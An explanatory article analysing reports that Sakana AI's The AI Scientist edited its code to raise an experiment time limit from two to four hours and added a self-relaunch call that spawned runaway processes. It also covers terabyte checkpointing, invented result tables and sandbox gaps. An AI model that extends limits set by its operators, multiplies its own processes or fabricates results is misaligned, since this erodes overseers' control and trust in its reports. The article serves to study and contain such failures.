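# The Sakana AI Scientist's edits to its own time limit in 2024

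## How The AI Scientist ran its experiments

The AI Scientist is a program that uses large language models to carry out machine-learning research. It proposes an idea, writes and runs code to test it, and writes a paper about the outcome. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, released it in August 2024 with researchers at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia. The developers reported that when some experiments ran past a time limit, the program edited its code to lengthen the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, it wrote code that made the experiment restart itself, and the processes multiplied until a person stepped in. Each of these edits may have exploited a gap in the instructions or been an ordinary fault in machine-written code. Which explanation fits depends a good deal on how the program ran its experiments.

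### The system and its models

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full description of the system. In its launch post, Sakana AI said it had worked with Jakob Foerster's laboratory at Oxford and with Jeff Clune and Cong Lu at British Columbia. The trade press covered the story immediately, and SiliconANGLE (2024) published a report on 13 August.

The developers ran the system with each of four language models: GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, DeepSeek Coder from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Llama 3.1 405B from Meta. They could use the first two only through a paid online interface. DeepSeek and Meta had published their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. After reading the resulting papers, Lu and colleagues ranked those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and those by GPT-4o second.

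The developers did not train any of these models for the job. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, a later account by largely the same team, that the system works with existing models. A program sent prompts that told a general-purpose model to act as a researcher, then acted on the replies. One prompt describes the model as an ambitious PhD student who wants to publish.

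In reinforcement learning, a program that stumbles on a loophole is rewarded for it, and further training strengthens the habit. In The AI Scientist, a successful experiment only added text to what the model would read next and left its weights unchanged. Any tendency to lengthen a time limit therefore came from the models' earlier training or from the prompts and error messages they were given.

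Yamada and colleagues also describe a newer version, in which the model writes its own starting code and explores many variants of an experiment in parallel, with one hour for each. The older version, which started from human-written code, made the edits reported in 2024.

### One experiment, step by step

That starting code came in a template, a folder of small files for one research area. Lu and colleagues used three. One trains diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into samples that resemble the training data. Another trains a small language model on text such as the works of Shakespeare. The third studies "grokking", in which a network starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples. All three are deliberately small, and a training run on Shakespeare finishes within a few minutes.

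Each template is built around an experiment script, `experiment.py`, which trains a model and saves the results. Someone has to run this script once, unchanged, to produce a baseline. In the code's README, *The AI Scientist*, the developers tell users to do this on their own machine because run times on different hardware are not comparable.

Lu and colleagues follow one example closely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started from the diffusion template, where the data are points on a plane that form simple shapes, including a dinosaur. It proposed splitting the network into two branches, one for the overall shape and one for local detail, and letting the network learn how much weight to give each.

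1. The harness, which is the program surrounding the model, sent a prompt to Aider, an open-source coding assistant through which the model edited files. The prompt contained the title and plan of the idea, the number of experiments allowed, the baseline results and the command that would start the script.
2. The model listed the experiments it would run and wrote the changes to `experiment.py` for the first of them. Aider applied the changes to the file. In the example they replaced the single network with two and added a small third network to set the weights.
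3. The harness ran the command `python experiment.py --out_dir=run_1`. The number rises by one with each experiment, and the script saves its results in a folder of that name.
4. If the script finished, the harness returned the results to the model. The model wrote notes on them in the style of a laboratory journal, revised its plan if need be, and edited the script for the next experiment.
5. If the script crashed or ran out of time, the harness returned the error instead, for the model to repair the code, and then ran the script again.
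6. After the last experiment the model edited a second script, `plot.py`, to draw the figures, and described each figure in its notes.

In the example, the model reworked the network that set the weights after poor early results. On the dinosaur data, the final estimated distance between the generated and real points was 0.862, compared with 0.989 for the baseline.

A time-limit edit can arise at the fifth step. The model received both crashes and time-outs as failed runs and had a chance to repair the code. A crash usually requires a fix to the script, but a time-out can be resolved either by reducing the experiment's work or by giving it more time. A programmer would probably ask whoever set the limit before extending it, but the loop had no step at which the model could ask anyone. Aider had the record of earlier edits and runs at every stage, including any previous repairs when a run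 failed a second or third time.

### What the model could edit

The system involved two bodies of code, which accounts of the episode can easily confuse. The experiment script was the code under study, and the model's task was to change it. The harness was the code around that script. A copy of the released code on the hosting site Hugging Face, *AI-Scientist*, has a separate harness file for each stage of the work. The table lists these files alongside those of a template.

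| File | What it does | Open to the model for editing? |
|---|---|---|
| `experiment.py` | Trains the model under study and saves the results | Yes |
| `plot.py` | Draws the figures | Yes |
| `notes.txt` | Holds the journal of experiments and figures | Yes |
| `latex/template.tex` | Becomes the paper | Yes, in the writing stage |
| `prompt.json`, `seed_ideas.json` | Describe the research area and give example ideas | No |
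| `launch_scientist.py` | Starts the whole run | No |
| `generate_ideas.py` | Prompts for ideas and checks them against the literature | No |
| `perform_experiments.py` | Sends the experiment prompts, runs the script, applies the time limit, returns results and errors | No |
| `perform_writeup.py`, `perform_review.py` | Direct the writing and the review | No |

In the released version, the time limit is in `perform_experiments.py`, a file the model was not asked to edit. Changing the limit there would be more serious than lengthening a limit in the experiment script, which the model was told to edit, because the model would have gone beyond its assignment and altered the conditions of its own work. The phrase "its own code" could describe either edit.

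The relaunch edit served no purpose because the harness already starts the script after every round of editing. A script that also starts itself only adds more copies.

Aider was limited by which files the harness passed to it. The experiment script, however, ran as an ordinary Python program. The released system had little sandboxing, or isolation that restricts what running code can reach, so the script could start other processes or fill the disk.

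### Limits on time and computing

Lu and colleagues list the settings for the final experiments in their paper. Each idea got at most five experiments, and each experiment got at most four attempts. The experiment script could run for 7,200 seconds (two hours) before the harness stopped it, and the plotting script had 600 seconds. The paper is not quite consistent about the number of attempts. The settings allow four, but in the main text the model re-attempts a failed experiment up to four times, which could mean five attempts in all. Yamada and colleagues also give the 7,200-second limit and describe up to four cycles of re-attempts.

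A full run used one model and one template to work through about fifty ideas, and took about 12 hours on eight H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips. That is 96 chip-hours, or slightly under two per idea, including coding and writing. The limits allowed a single idea up to forty hours (five experiments, four attempts at each, two hours per attempt). If each chip handled one idea at a time, as in the code's option for parallel runs, the average idea took less time in total than the limit for one attempt at one experiment. Time-outs must have been the exception in these runs. The edits that the developers reported may come from earlier runs with a tighter limit, since nothing ties them to the published settings.

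The limits were meant to save money. Lu and colleagues estimate that a finished paper cost about $10 to $15, nearly all of it in language model fees, and they attribute the negligible cost of the experiments to the constraints they had imposed. A longer limit would have used some more of the developers' computing time. It would not in itself have falsified a result, although an experiment that trains for longer than its baseline can look better for that reason alone.

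### Before and after the experiments

The experiments were the middle part of a longer process. First, the model read the template and the ideas already on file, proposed a new idea, scored it for interest, novelty and feasibility, and had three rounds to refine it. It then searched the Semantic Scholar database for up to ten rounds, and the system discarded ideas too close to published work. After the experiments, the model used its notes and figures to fill in a blank conference paper section by section, with twenty more rounds of searching for references and five for correcting errors in the typesetting code. An automated reviewer built on GPT-4o then scored the paper under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Lu and colleagues tested this reviewer on 500 papers submitted to another conference and found that it matched the real decisions about 70 percent of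 the time; human reviewers had reached 73 percent in an earlier experiment at NeurIPS. The automated reviewer gave the paper on two-branch diffusion an overall score of 5 and recommended rejection.

In the full design, the reviewer's scores go back into the archive of ideas and influence what the model proposes next. For the published runs, the developers left out this step and generated all the ideas first, so that they could work on many at once. While editing an experiment, a model therefore got back the numbers the script had saved, or an error, but no review scores. Anyone explaining the time-limit edit as an attempt to get a better review would have to assume that the model was anticipating reviews it never saw.

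### Specification gaming and instrumental convergence

Discussions of the episode often use the AI safety term "specification gaming", which means behaviour that meets the literal terms of a task or measure without achieving what its designer intended. The AI Scientist's own research includes a simple example. In the language-modelling template, the main measure is perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. Lu and colleagues found that a few of the generated ideas leaked information about later text to the model while it was making predictions. Perplexity fell, much as an exam mark rises when the candidate has seen the answers, but the model was no better at prediction. The definition does not mention motive, so the leak counts as gaming whether the language model that wrote the code intended it or made a mistake that happened to improve the score.

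Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation, because these help with almost any goal. Whether The AI Scientist's edits are evidence for the thesis depends on why it made them. A longer time limit allows more computing time, and a script that restarts itself keeps running, so both edits resemble what the thesis predicts. But a program that keeps itself running because of a misread instruction is not seeking anything by doing so, and its behaviour is not evidence for the thesis.

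## What the developers reported and how the system was sandboxed

Nearly all first-hand knowledge of the edits comes from the people who built The AI Scientist. They described the edits in the paper and launch post of August 2024, in the supplement to their 2026 journal article, and in a collection of anecdotes published in August 2026. These accounts are most like case reports in medicine, in which a doctor describes something striking in one or a few patients. A case report can establish that something happens well before anyone knows how often or why.

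### The behaviours in the 2024 paper

Lu and colleagues give the fullest list in a passage on safe code execution near the end of their paper. They report four kinds of unwanted behaviour and one helpful repair.

In one run, the model added a system call (here, a request for the operating system to run a command) that made the experiment script start itself again. Each copy then started another, and the number of Python processes grew out of control until someone intervened by hand.

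In another run the model changed the code to save a checkpoint after every update step. A checkpoint is a copy of the network's weights during training, and programmers usually save one at intervals so that they don't lose the whole run if it crashes. Saving at every step took up nearly a terabyte of storage. The networks in the templates are small, but training involves many updates, and ten thousand checkpoints of a hundred megabytes each would take up a terabyte. Lu and colleagues do not mention any storage limit that this edit bypassed, and the extra copies could not have improved any result.

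Lu and colleagues report that in some cases, when experiments ran too long, the model tried to extend the time limit instead of trying to shorten the run. They call this creative and add that bypassing an experimenter's constraints may have implications for AI safety. They make no such remark about the relaunch edit or the checkpoints.

The model also occasionally imported unfamiliar Python libraries, which the developers do not name. An unknown library could do harm because its code runs as soon as a script imports it. But a script can import only what is already on the machine, and otherwise stops with an error. Lu and colleagues do not say whether the libraries were already there, whether the scripts installed them, or whether the imports failed. A failed import would be an ordinary bug, but installing a library would have brought outside code onto the machine.

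The helpful repair was to the grokking template, where the developers had forgotten to create the folder for the results. Lu and colleagues report that every run that ended in a paper caught and fixed this error when it occurred. The four models finished 104 papers from that template, so the repair may well have happened dozens of times. But the claim is weaker than it sounds, because a run that didn't fix the error would have had no saved results to write up and could hardly have ended in a paper.

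The repair is still a useful comparison for the time-limit edit, since both probably arose at the same point in the loop. The harness returned an error, and the model changed the code to remove it. In the case of the missing folder, the developers wanted the error removed too.

### Four accounts from one team

In its launch post, Sakana AI covered only the relaunch edit and the time-limit edit, under the heading "Bloopers", with images of the code. Yamada and colleagues left the edits out of the main text of their article in *Nature* and referred readers to the supplement for a fuller account of failures and risks. The supplement repeats a shortened version of the 2024 passage.

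The fourth account is more of a recollection. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collect 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised the researchers working on them. For The AI Scientist, they quote a statement its developers gave them and reprint versions of the 2024 images.

| | Lu and colleagues, paper, 2024 | Sakana AI, launch post, 2024 | Yamada and colleagues, supplement, 2026 | Dharna and colleagues, recollection, 2026 |
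|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaunch edit | One run, in the experiment file | One run, "its own execution script" | One run, no file named | One run, "its own execution script"; a caption has the experiment script |
| How the relaunching ended | Someone intervened | Not stated | Not stated | The script crashed |
| Time-limit edit | "In some cases" | One case | "Sometimes" | One case, from two hours to four |
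| Checkpoints | Nearly a terabyte | Not mentioned | Nearly a terabyte | Not mentioned |
| Unfamiliar libraries | Occasionally | Not mentioned | Occasionally | Not mentioned |
| Missing results folder | Repaired, grokking template | Not mentioned | Repaired, template not named | Not mentioned |
| Sandboxing at the time | "Minimal" | Not described; proposed as a remedy | "Minimal" | "Controlled sandbox" |

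Agreement among the four sources adds little evidence because they all go back to the same people, so their disagreements are more informative. Cong Lu and Jeff Clune co-wrote both the 2024 paper and *AI Finds A Way*, and the developers' statement in the latter repeats sentences from the launch post almost word for word.

One difference between the accounts is the number of time-limit edits. Lu and colleagues report several, whereas Sakana AI describes one, though the company may have picked it as an example. Chance could explain a single edit, since language models occasionally write odd code. But if the edit recurs whenever experiments run too long, that suggests something in the models or the prompts regularly produces it.

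The accounts also differ on which file the model changed. Lu and colleagues place the relaunch edit in the experiment file, which the model was assigned to edit. The launch post's phrase, "its own execution script", could easily be taken to mean the harness, but it also fits `experiment.py`, since the harness executes that script. Dharna and colleagues also place the relaunch call in `experiment.py` in a caption. The relaunch edit therefore seems to have been a change to the experiment script that the launch post described loosely. For the time-limit edit, all four accounts refer to "the code" or the system's "own code", which could mean either code the model was assigned to edit or code outside that assignment. The images of the code are better evidence of where that limit was.

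The caption in *AI Finds A Way* shows that one edit raised the time limit from two hours to four. Lu and colleagues wrote that the model extended the limit "arbitrarily", which might suggest an enormous number or no limit at all. The published settings also have a two-hour limit, which makes it less likely that the edit came from an early run with a tighter limit.

According to the 2024 paper, a person stepped in after the relaunch edit, whereas the 2026 statement says the script crashed. Both may be true. According to the caption, the model used the Python function `os.system`, which normally makes a script wait until the command it started finishes. Each copy would then wait for the next while holding its own memory, and the chain would grow until the machine ran short of a resource or a person stopped it. The harness's time limit may have been little help, because stopping a program on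 Linux, for which the developers designed the code, does not by itself stop other programs it has started.

The disagreement about sandboxing matters most, because a program that gets past a working sandbox has defeated a barrier, while one that fills a disk with no set limit has not. In 2024 Lu and colleagues wrote that the system had "minimal direct sandboxing" in its code, and the 2026 supplement keeps most of that phrase. In the statement for *AI Finds A Way*, the developers recall a "controlled sandbox", and Dharna and colleagues add that the system sometimes targeted the sandbox itself.

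The two descriptions are compatible if the developers ran the whole system on machines separate from their other work, with little protection in the code itself. Even then, they cannot have tightly limited storage or the number of processes, or the system would not have produced the terabyte of checkpoints and the runaway copies. The 2024 description deserves more weight because the developers wrote it soon after the events and it admits a shortcoming of their own system.

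The developers also attributed motives to the system more freely over time. The 2024 paper gives no motive for any of the edits. In the launch post, Sakana AI wrote that the system was trying to increase its chance of success. The 2026 statement refers to "sneaky ways" of running code for longer and gives the relaunch edit as an example, although the 2024 paper does not connect that edit with the time limit. The developers cited no new evidence for the change. The motive is also hard to reconcile with the effect of the relaunch edit, since a script that waits on an endless chain of copies never finishes and so never returns its results to the harness.

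### What the case report can establish

None of the four accounts gives the number of runs in which the model made such edits, and the word "run" is ambiguous. Lu and colleagues use it for a launch that works through about fifty ideas, for the work on a single idea, and for a single experiment. Their published results cover 616 ideas from twelve launches, one for each pairing of a model with a template. One relaunch edit could therefore mean one in twelve runs or one in several hundred, depending on the definition. The edit could also have come from earlier, unpublished trials, in which case neither figure applies.

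The developers also do not say which model made each edit or, except for the missing folder, which template was involved. If a single weak model made all the edits, that would point towards poor coding, whereas the prompts or the harness would be a likelier source if all four models made them. The template matters because some experiments might exceed the time limit more easily than others. The language-modelling template trains on three bodies of text, one of them three times, so a modified experiment there might time out more easily than one on points in a plane. If the time-limit edits all came from that template, they would reflect where time-outs occur as much as how the models respond to them.

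It is also unclear whether any time-limit edit worked. In all four accounts, the model "tried" or "attempted" to extend the limit. Lu and colleagues also refer to bypassing constraints, which suggests an edit worked, but they describe no experiment that ran longer as a result. If the harness set the limit in those runs, as it does in the released code, changing a number in the experiment script would not have given the experiment more time.

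Full logs could answer most of these questions. Lu and colleagues kept copies of all files at the time of execution, and they state in the README that they released all runs and data from the paper. None of the four accounts links an edit to a particular run in that release. Without the log, a reader cannot see which error came before the edit, whether the model had already tried to speed up the experiment, or what the harness did next.

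The reports still justify believing that the edits happened. The developers could see the edits and published images of two of them. They also had little to gain from inventing awkward details such as the wasted terabyte and the folder they forgot to create. Their choice of what to publicize is a bigger concern than their honesty. Sakana AI was introducing a new system, and the summary at the top of its launch post uses the edits, with an exclamation mark, to encourage people to read on. The post left out the checkpoints and the unfamiliar libraries, which look more like ordinary sloppy programming, so anyone who read only the post saw just the two edits that are easiest to interpret as part of a plan.

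The developers chose these cases because they were striking, so the cases cannot show that such edits were typical. They also cannot show whether the model exploited a gap in its instructions or wrote a bad repair. Distinguishing the two requires the ordinary failures too, and the developers did not intend the passage on safe code execution as a count of those.

### Protection in the 2024 system

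The existing limits on time, attempts and editable files were mostly part of the harness and did little to restrict what the script could do once it was running.

Internet access is a partial exception, because Lu and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper that the system could not download larger datasets and that they had limited it to small ones. This was probably a missing feature rather than a blocked connection, since they warn users about web access in the README. They also warn about dangerous packages and code that starts new processes, both of which match behaviours in the paper, and they tell users to run the system in a container. This warning was in place by 25 August 2024, within two weeks of the release.

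A container is a closed-off environment with its own files and its own list of running processes. The README points to one that a volunteer contributed for the container program Docker, stored in a folder for experimental code. The two sample commands in the README would not have prevented much of what the developers reported, because they leave the network open and set no limit on memory, storage or the number of processes. Docker sets no such limits by default. Both commands also pass the user's OpenAI key into the container, where the experiment script could read it.

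This container holds the entire system, including the harness and the experiment script. It protects the other files on the user's machine, but it does not protect the harness from the script, because both are inside it.

*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) describes an outside test in which a third-year computer science student installed the system on two computers and tried it first on a consumer laptop. The study's repository includes a definition file for Singularity, another container program. The stated purpose is to help others reproduce and modify the experiments, with no mention of containment as a reason.

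### Which measures would have stopped which edits

In 2024, Lu and colleagues recommended running the system in containers, restricting its internet access and limiting its storage. Each measure addresses a different problem, and none is aimed at the time limit.

Containers would have made the relaunch edit easier to clean up, since stopping a container ends every process inside it. The copies would still have multiplied until somebody stopped the container. A cap on the number of processes addresses the relaunch edit directly, because the operating system eventually refuses to start another copy. The 2024 list does not include one, although the relaunch edit is the first behaviour described in the same passage. Yamada and colleagues added a cap in the 2026 supplement.

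A storage limit would have stopped the checkpoints long before they reached a terabyte. The script would have failed with a disk-full error, which the harness would have returned to the model, and the model could have gone back to saving less often. The model might also have tried to write somewhere else, so the limit has to cover every location the script can write to.

Restricting internet access mainly addresses the risk from unfamiliar libraries. Without a connection, a script cannot download a new package, and a malicious package already on the machine cannot send anything out. Lu and colleagues make one exception, for the literature database Semantic Scholar, but the harness also had to reach GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet online. The experiment script doesn't need a connection in the 2024 templates, which use data that the user prepares beforehand, so separating the script from the harness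 would make it possible to block the script's connection completely. Some experiments in the newer version of The AI Scientist do need a connection, because Yamada and colleagues let it write code that loads datasets from Hugging Face.

If the timer is in the experiment script, the model can change it while doing its assigned work, whether or not the script runs in a container. Editing the script has no effect on a timer in a separate program. The released harness is such a program, but only the choice of editable files protects the harness from the script.

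The developers' description of the repaired results folder as a benefit of having few guardrails is doubtful. The repair needed permission to edit the experiment script and to create a folder in the working directory, and a sensible sandbox allows both. All the measures on the developers' list could have been in force without preventing the repair or the unexpected plots, which they also count as a benefit.

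### Limits outside the agent's code

Some later research agents isolate the experiment from the program that supervises it. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes one that runs each experiment in its own Docker container and deletes the container afterwards. The default time limit is between 300 and 600 seconds, memory is limited to 8 gigabytes, and the experiment runs without administrator rights. By default, the container has network access while it installs packages and collects data, and the system cuts the connection before the experiment script starts.

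That system also inspects the code before running it. It rejects scripts that call `os.system` or several similar functions, and it checks every import against a list of approved libraries. This inspection would have blocked the relaunch edit, as the caption in *AI Finds A Way* describes it, and any script that imported an unapproved library. It catches only what its designers thought to list, though, and a script can start a copy of itself in more than one way. The time and memory limits apply however the script is written.

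*AutoResearchClaw* lists no disk space limit among these settings, but the 600-second time limit also helps restrict how much data a script can write. A script would have to write about 1.7 gigabytes per second to reach a terabyte in that time.

AI agents still sometimes fill disks. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), a study of agents that try to trigger known software flaws, reports that the smallest model got into a loop in a preliminary run and filled the writable disk. The researchers then made most of the file system read-only and capped the temporary folders at 8 and 2 gigabytes. The only other place the agent could write was the task folder. The case resembles the problem with The AI Scientist's checkpoints, and because the smallest model caused it, a weak model stuck in a loop is enough to explain what happened in the 2026 study.

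The same study shows that even a careful sandbox can have a gap. Its containers had no compiler, to keep agents from building the target program and testing their attempts privately. But for one task, the archive still contained a compiled copy of the program from an earlier build, and agents ran it in 27 of 36 runs.

*Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes an agent that runs studies with human participants, analyses the data, and sets the time limit for its own code. The limit has a fixed ceiling that the agent cannot raise. The system also caps storage and vets each package the agent requests, for example by checking whether its name is a near-misspelling of a well-known one. Because the designers let the agent choose its time limit, it may double the limit from two hours to four if the ceiling allows. The AI Scientist's developers had not given it that choice, and an edit of the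 same size became an anecdote about AI safety.

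## What the screenshots, prompts and released code show

Sakana AI's launch post included two screenshots of code written by the model, one for each edit. They are the best evidence of what the model changed and include the reasons it gave at the time.

In the time-limit screenshot, the model wrote that run 2 had timed out after 7,200 seconds and that `experiment.py` had to change. It listed two remedies, raising the limit or adding a way to handle time-outs, and chose the first. In the relaunch screenshot, the model added a system call that started the script again, and wrote that the next experiment would begin automatically once the current one had finished.

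Neither explanation mentions getting around a restriction. This is limited evidence that the model wasn't trying to do so, since a language model can write a plausible reason that has little to do with what produced the code. But nobody was questioning the model about the edits when it wrote the explanations, so it had no obvious reason to make excuses.

The remark about the time-out also shows that the model set out to change the experiment script. The developers' accounts of that edit leave unclear which file was involved.

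### The timer in the experiment script

In August 2024 an outside reader compared the screenshots with the released code and worked out much of what is known about the timer. In the time-limit screenshot, the script reads the clock with Python's `time.time()` and compares the result with a variable called `og_t0`, which holds an earlier reading. A timer of this type looks roughly like the following simplified example, which is not the model's code:

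```python
og_t0 = time.time()

for step in range(max_steps):
    if time.time() - og_t0 > 7200:
        break
    train_one_step()
```

The script records the time at the start. It checks the time again before each training step and stops training if more than 7,200 seconds have passed. Anyone who can edit the script can raise the limit to four hours by changing 7200 to 14400.

The released code has no such inner timer, only the limit in the harness. The released templates still contain `og_t0`, but only to measure how long a run takes. Lu and colleagues list this run time among the numbers that the language-modelling template saves. The limit in the screenshot must therefore have come from an earlier version of a template or from a change made during the run.

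The reader concluded that the launch post was wrong about the edit. Sakana AI described the system as "modifying and launching its own execution script", but the model had changed part of an experiment, as the developers had asked it to. The file name in the model's remark supports this. But the developers may have put the limit in that file and expected it to stay there.

The reader also found that neither screenshot matched anything in the released experiment logs. Lu and colleagues say the release contains all runs and data from the paper, so the screenshots probably come from trials during development. The released logs could still contain other time-limit edits, because the paper reports several and the screenshots show only one.

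If the screenshots do come from development, the model may have been working from different prompts. Lu and colleagues mention changing the writing prompt, an early version of which always required confidence intervals and ablations (tests that remove one part of a method at a time). When the system had not run those tests, it sometimes invented a whole table of results, so the developers told it to include only results it had observed. They may have revised the experiment prompt as well. An earlier version could have contained a rule about the time limit, which would weaken the reader's case, or its instructions about who runs the script could have been even less clear.

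The reader opened an issue on GitHub, where the developers host the code, asking for clarification. The closest thing to an answer is the developers' statement in *AI Finds A Way*, published two years later. It repeats the phrase "its own execution script" but does not identify the version of the code, the template or the log. Dharna and colleagues add that the time limits were "hardcoded", or written into the program as fixed numbers. That could describe a limit in the experiment script or in the harness.

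### What the model knew about the limit

Lu and colleagues print the experiment prompt in an appendix. It matches the prompt in the released harness file, as reproduced in *perform experiments*, a user's notes on that file.

The prompt opens with the title and plan of the idea. It then gives the number of runs available, an instruction to list the planned experiments, and the baseline results, so that the model need not repeat them. It ends with instructions about running the script. The only resource limit is the number of runs, and the prompt contains nothing about how long a run may take.

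The appendix contains only a selection of the prompts, and Aider adds its own instructions. The outside reader checked the released code more widely and found no instruction or comment against changing the time limit, and nothing explaining that some code belonged to the experiment and some to the harness around it.

The closest thing to a rule is a warning in the idea-generation prompt that the model "will not have access to any additional resources or datasets". The warning is meant to keep the ideas feasible, though computing time could count as a resource. Only the chosen idea's title and plan carry over to the experiment prompt, so the warning probably was not in the model's context when it edited the script.

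In their 2026 statement, the developers recall giving the system a two-hour budget. The printed prompt doesn't mention this budget, which suggests that the model received no information about it until a run failed. A message that a run timed out after 7,200 seconds gives the length of the limit, but not who set it or why. A programmer who received that message and then found a two-hour limit in the file open for editing would naturally assume that the limit in the file had caused the timeout.

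This makes the edit easier to understand, but it still wasn't a good fix. The model could have inferred that someone had chosen two hours for a reason, and that a faster experiment would be consistent with that choice wherever the limit was. Whether a program can game a limit that nobody has stated is a separate question.

### A three-hour experiment with one timer or two

The location of the limit determines whether the edit could have worked. Suppose an experiment needs three hours, the script contains an inner timer set to two hours, and the model raises the timer to four. The table compares that fix with cutting the training work by 40 percent, which shortens the experiment to one hour and 48 minutes.

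| Repair | Inner timer only | Inner timer and a two-hour limit in the harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | The script stops at two hours | The harness stops the script at two hours |
| Raise the inner limit to four hours | The experiment finishes after three hours | The harness stops the script at two hours |
| Cut the training work by 40 percent | The experiment finishes after 1 hour 48 minutes | The experiment finishes after 1 hour 48 minutes |

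If the inner timer is the only one, the edit works, and the experiment uses an hour more than the developers intended. If the harness has its own limit, the edit achieves nothing, and the model receives the same message as before after using one of its four attempts and another two hours of computing. If it kept raising the inner limit, it would use all four attempts and eight hours without a result.

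Reducing the amount of work succeeds wherever the time limit is set, so a model that did not know where it was set would have done better to choose that repair. However, a shorter training run may give a worse result or no longer test the original idea.

The other remedy on the model's list, a mechanism for handling time-outs, could also have worked. For example, the script could stop training after an hour and fifty minutes and save its results before the harness ended the run. That requires a lower inner limit, whereas the model wrote a higher one. The model would also need to record in its notes that the run was unfinished, so that nobody compared the results directly with a complete baseline.

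### Who wrote the timer

The outside reader attributed the inner timer to an early template that had contained one, and thought the developers later moved the limit to the harness. This fits the developers' references to "our timeout limit" and to constraints that the experimenter had imposed, which would be odd descriptions of a limit the model had set for itself.

The model could also have added the timer during an earlier repair, writing a two-hour check into the script after a first time-out and then raising it to four hours when the next attempt also failed. In that case, the developers' limit was always in the harness, and the edit in the screenshot changed only the model's own addition.

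Much of the evidence fits either account. The variable name `og_t0` suggests a link to the developers' template, but a model adding a timer would have found the name already in the file and could have reused it. The missing logs don't settle the question, since an early template and an unpublished repair would both be absent from the release. *AI Finds A Way* says in a caption that the model "doubled down" on changing the limit, which could refer to a second attempt at the same repair or be a joke about doubling two hours to four.

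The time-out message is more useful, because it suggests that the harness stopped the run from outside. When an inner timer like the one in the example above ends training, the script can still save its results and finish normally, so the harness would have no time-out to report. But the model was responding to a failed run, identified by its number and by a time of 7,200 seconds, which is also the harness's published limit.

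If so, a two-hour timer inside the script could never have stopped a run, because the harness starts counting when it launches the script, before the script's own timer can start, and would always reach two hours first. Developers who already had a limit in the harness would have had little reason to add a second one of the same length to the template, but a model guessing at a fix after reading a time-out message might well have added one.

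The evidence therefore slightly favours the view that the model added the timer and that the edit had no effect, but this is an inference from a single line of text in a screenshot. An early template could have contained a timer that raised an error with the same wording, in which case the edit would have given the experiment two more hours of the developers' computing time.

Lu and colleagues mention that Aider wrote significant portions of the project's code, so a person might not have typed the time limit even if it was in the original template. The edit should be judged by whether the developers had adopted the limit before the run began, not by who typed it.

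### How the prompt may have led to the relaunch

The relaunch edit is easier to trace to the prompt. Lu and colleagues use three sentences to explain how experiments are run. The first reads, "After you complete each change, we will run the command", followed by the command that starts `experiment.py` with a numbered folder for the results. The second, in capitals, begins "YOUR PROPOSED CHANGE MUST USE THIS COMMAND FORMAT" and forbids additional arguments, the options typed after a script's name. The third tells the model that it can then implement the next item on its list.

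The developers meant that the harness would run the script, and that the script had to keep working with the same command after the model edited it. If the model added a learning-rate setting, for example, it had to write the value into the file, because the harness would not supply it on the command line.

The outside reader pointed out that the capitalised sentence, taken literally, could mean that the *change* itself must run the command. The model may have concluded that its edit had to include a line starting the next run. Its stated reason, that the next experiment would start automatically, fits this reading well.

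The word "we" in "we will run the command" may have added to the confusion. The developers did not explain in the prompt that a separate program runs the script. In scientific writing, "we" often includes everyone working on a study, and the developers had given the model the role of a researcher, so the model could have read the phrase as part of a shared plan that its code was supposed to carry out.

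Comparison with the prompt for drawing figures gives this explanation some support. That prompt also includes the words "we will be running the command", in this case for `plot.py`, but it does not require a particular command format. The developers do not report any plotting script that started itself. However, their list of incidents is selective, and the model has less reason to consider a next run when writing a plotting script.

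An ambiguous prompt cannot fully explain the relaunch, because the same text introduced the work on hundreds of ideas and the developers report a relaunch in only one run. The first of the three sentences is also fairly clear on its own. If the model had already completed an experiment, it would have received results from a script it had not started and could have inferred that something else was running the code. None of the accounts records when in the sequence the edit occurred.

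The model may instead have been copying a common programming habit. Researchers often write scripts that run experiments one after another so they can leave a machine working overnight. A model trained on a lot of such code could produce a similar line without misreading anything. This would also explain the word "automatically" in its stated reason.

In either case, the edit was badly suited to its stated purpose. The harness relied on the model to change the script between runs, so a script that restarted itself without those changes would repeat the same experiment. It could have run a new one only if the model had already written several experiments into the file and used the run number to choose between them. Even then, the script would have needed a stopping condition, such as ending after run 5.

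The prompt stated how many runs were available, so an endless series also broke the only resource limit the model had been given. Starting only the next experiment on the list would have stayed within that limit. The stated reason therefore suggests that the code was meant to start a permitted number of runs but lacked the line that would have enforced it.

### How the copies accumulate

The following example assumes that one experiment takes five minutes and that, as the model's explanation implies, the script ends with the `os.system` call, which makes it wait.

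1. The harness starts the first copy of the script, which trains for five minutes and saves its results.
2. The first copy reaches the added line and starts a second copy. It cannot exit until the second copy finishes, so it waits.
3. The second copy runs the same file. After five minutes it reaches the same line, starts a third copy and waits as well.
4. Each new copy does the same, and none of the earlier ones can exit.

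After an hour there are thirteen copies, and after two hours there are twenty-five. Only one copy trains at a time while the others wait, but a waiting program usually keeps the memory it has claimed. At three gigabytes each, the twenty-five copies would hold 75 gigabytes.

The copies multiply much faster if the call comes near the top of the script, because each copy then starts another as soon as it loads, before any training. At five seconds per copy, more than 700 would be running within an hour, and no experiment would ever begin. The developers described an uncontrolled increase in Python processes, which fits either placement, so their description does not show where the model put the call.

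The harness could have made the problem worse. It waits for the first copy to exit, which cannot happen while the chain continues. After two hours it would stop that copy and report a time-out, even though the training had taken five minutes. If it stopped only that copy, the other twenty-four would keep running. The model would then get another attempt, and unless the model removed the added line, the harness would start a second chain alongside the first.

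To the model, this failure would look like an experiment that had taken too long, so a relaunch edit could lead it to raise the time limit for a script that was never slow. There is no evidence that this happened. Sakana AI presents the two edits as separate cases, and the model's explanation in the time-limit screenshot does not mention a relaunch.

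## How often the system's code failed in ordinary runs

The relaunch edit looks like a coding mistake, and the time-limit edit may have been one too. The models often made mistakes, which makes that explanation more plausible. In the published runs, nearly four in ten ideas that reached the experiment stage failed to complete it.

### The developers' completion rates

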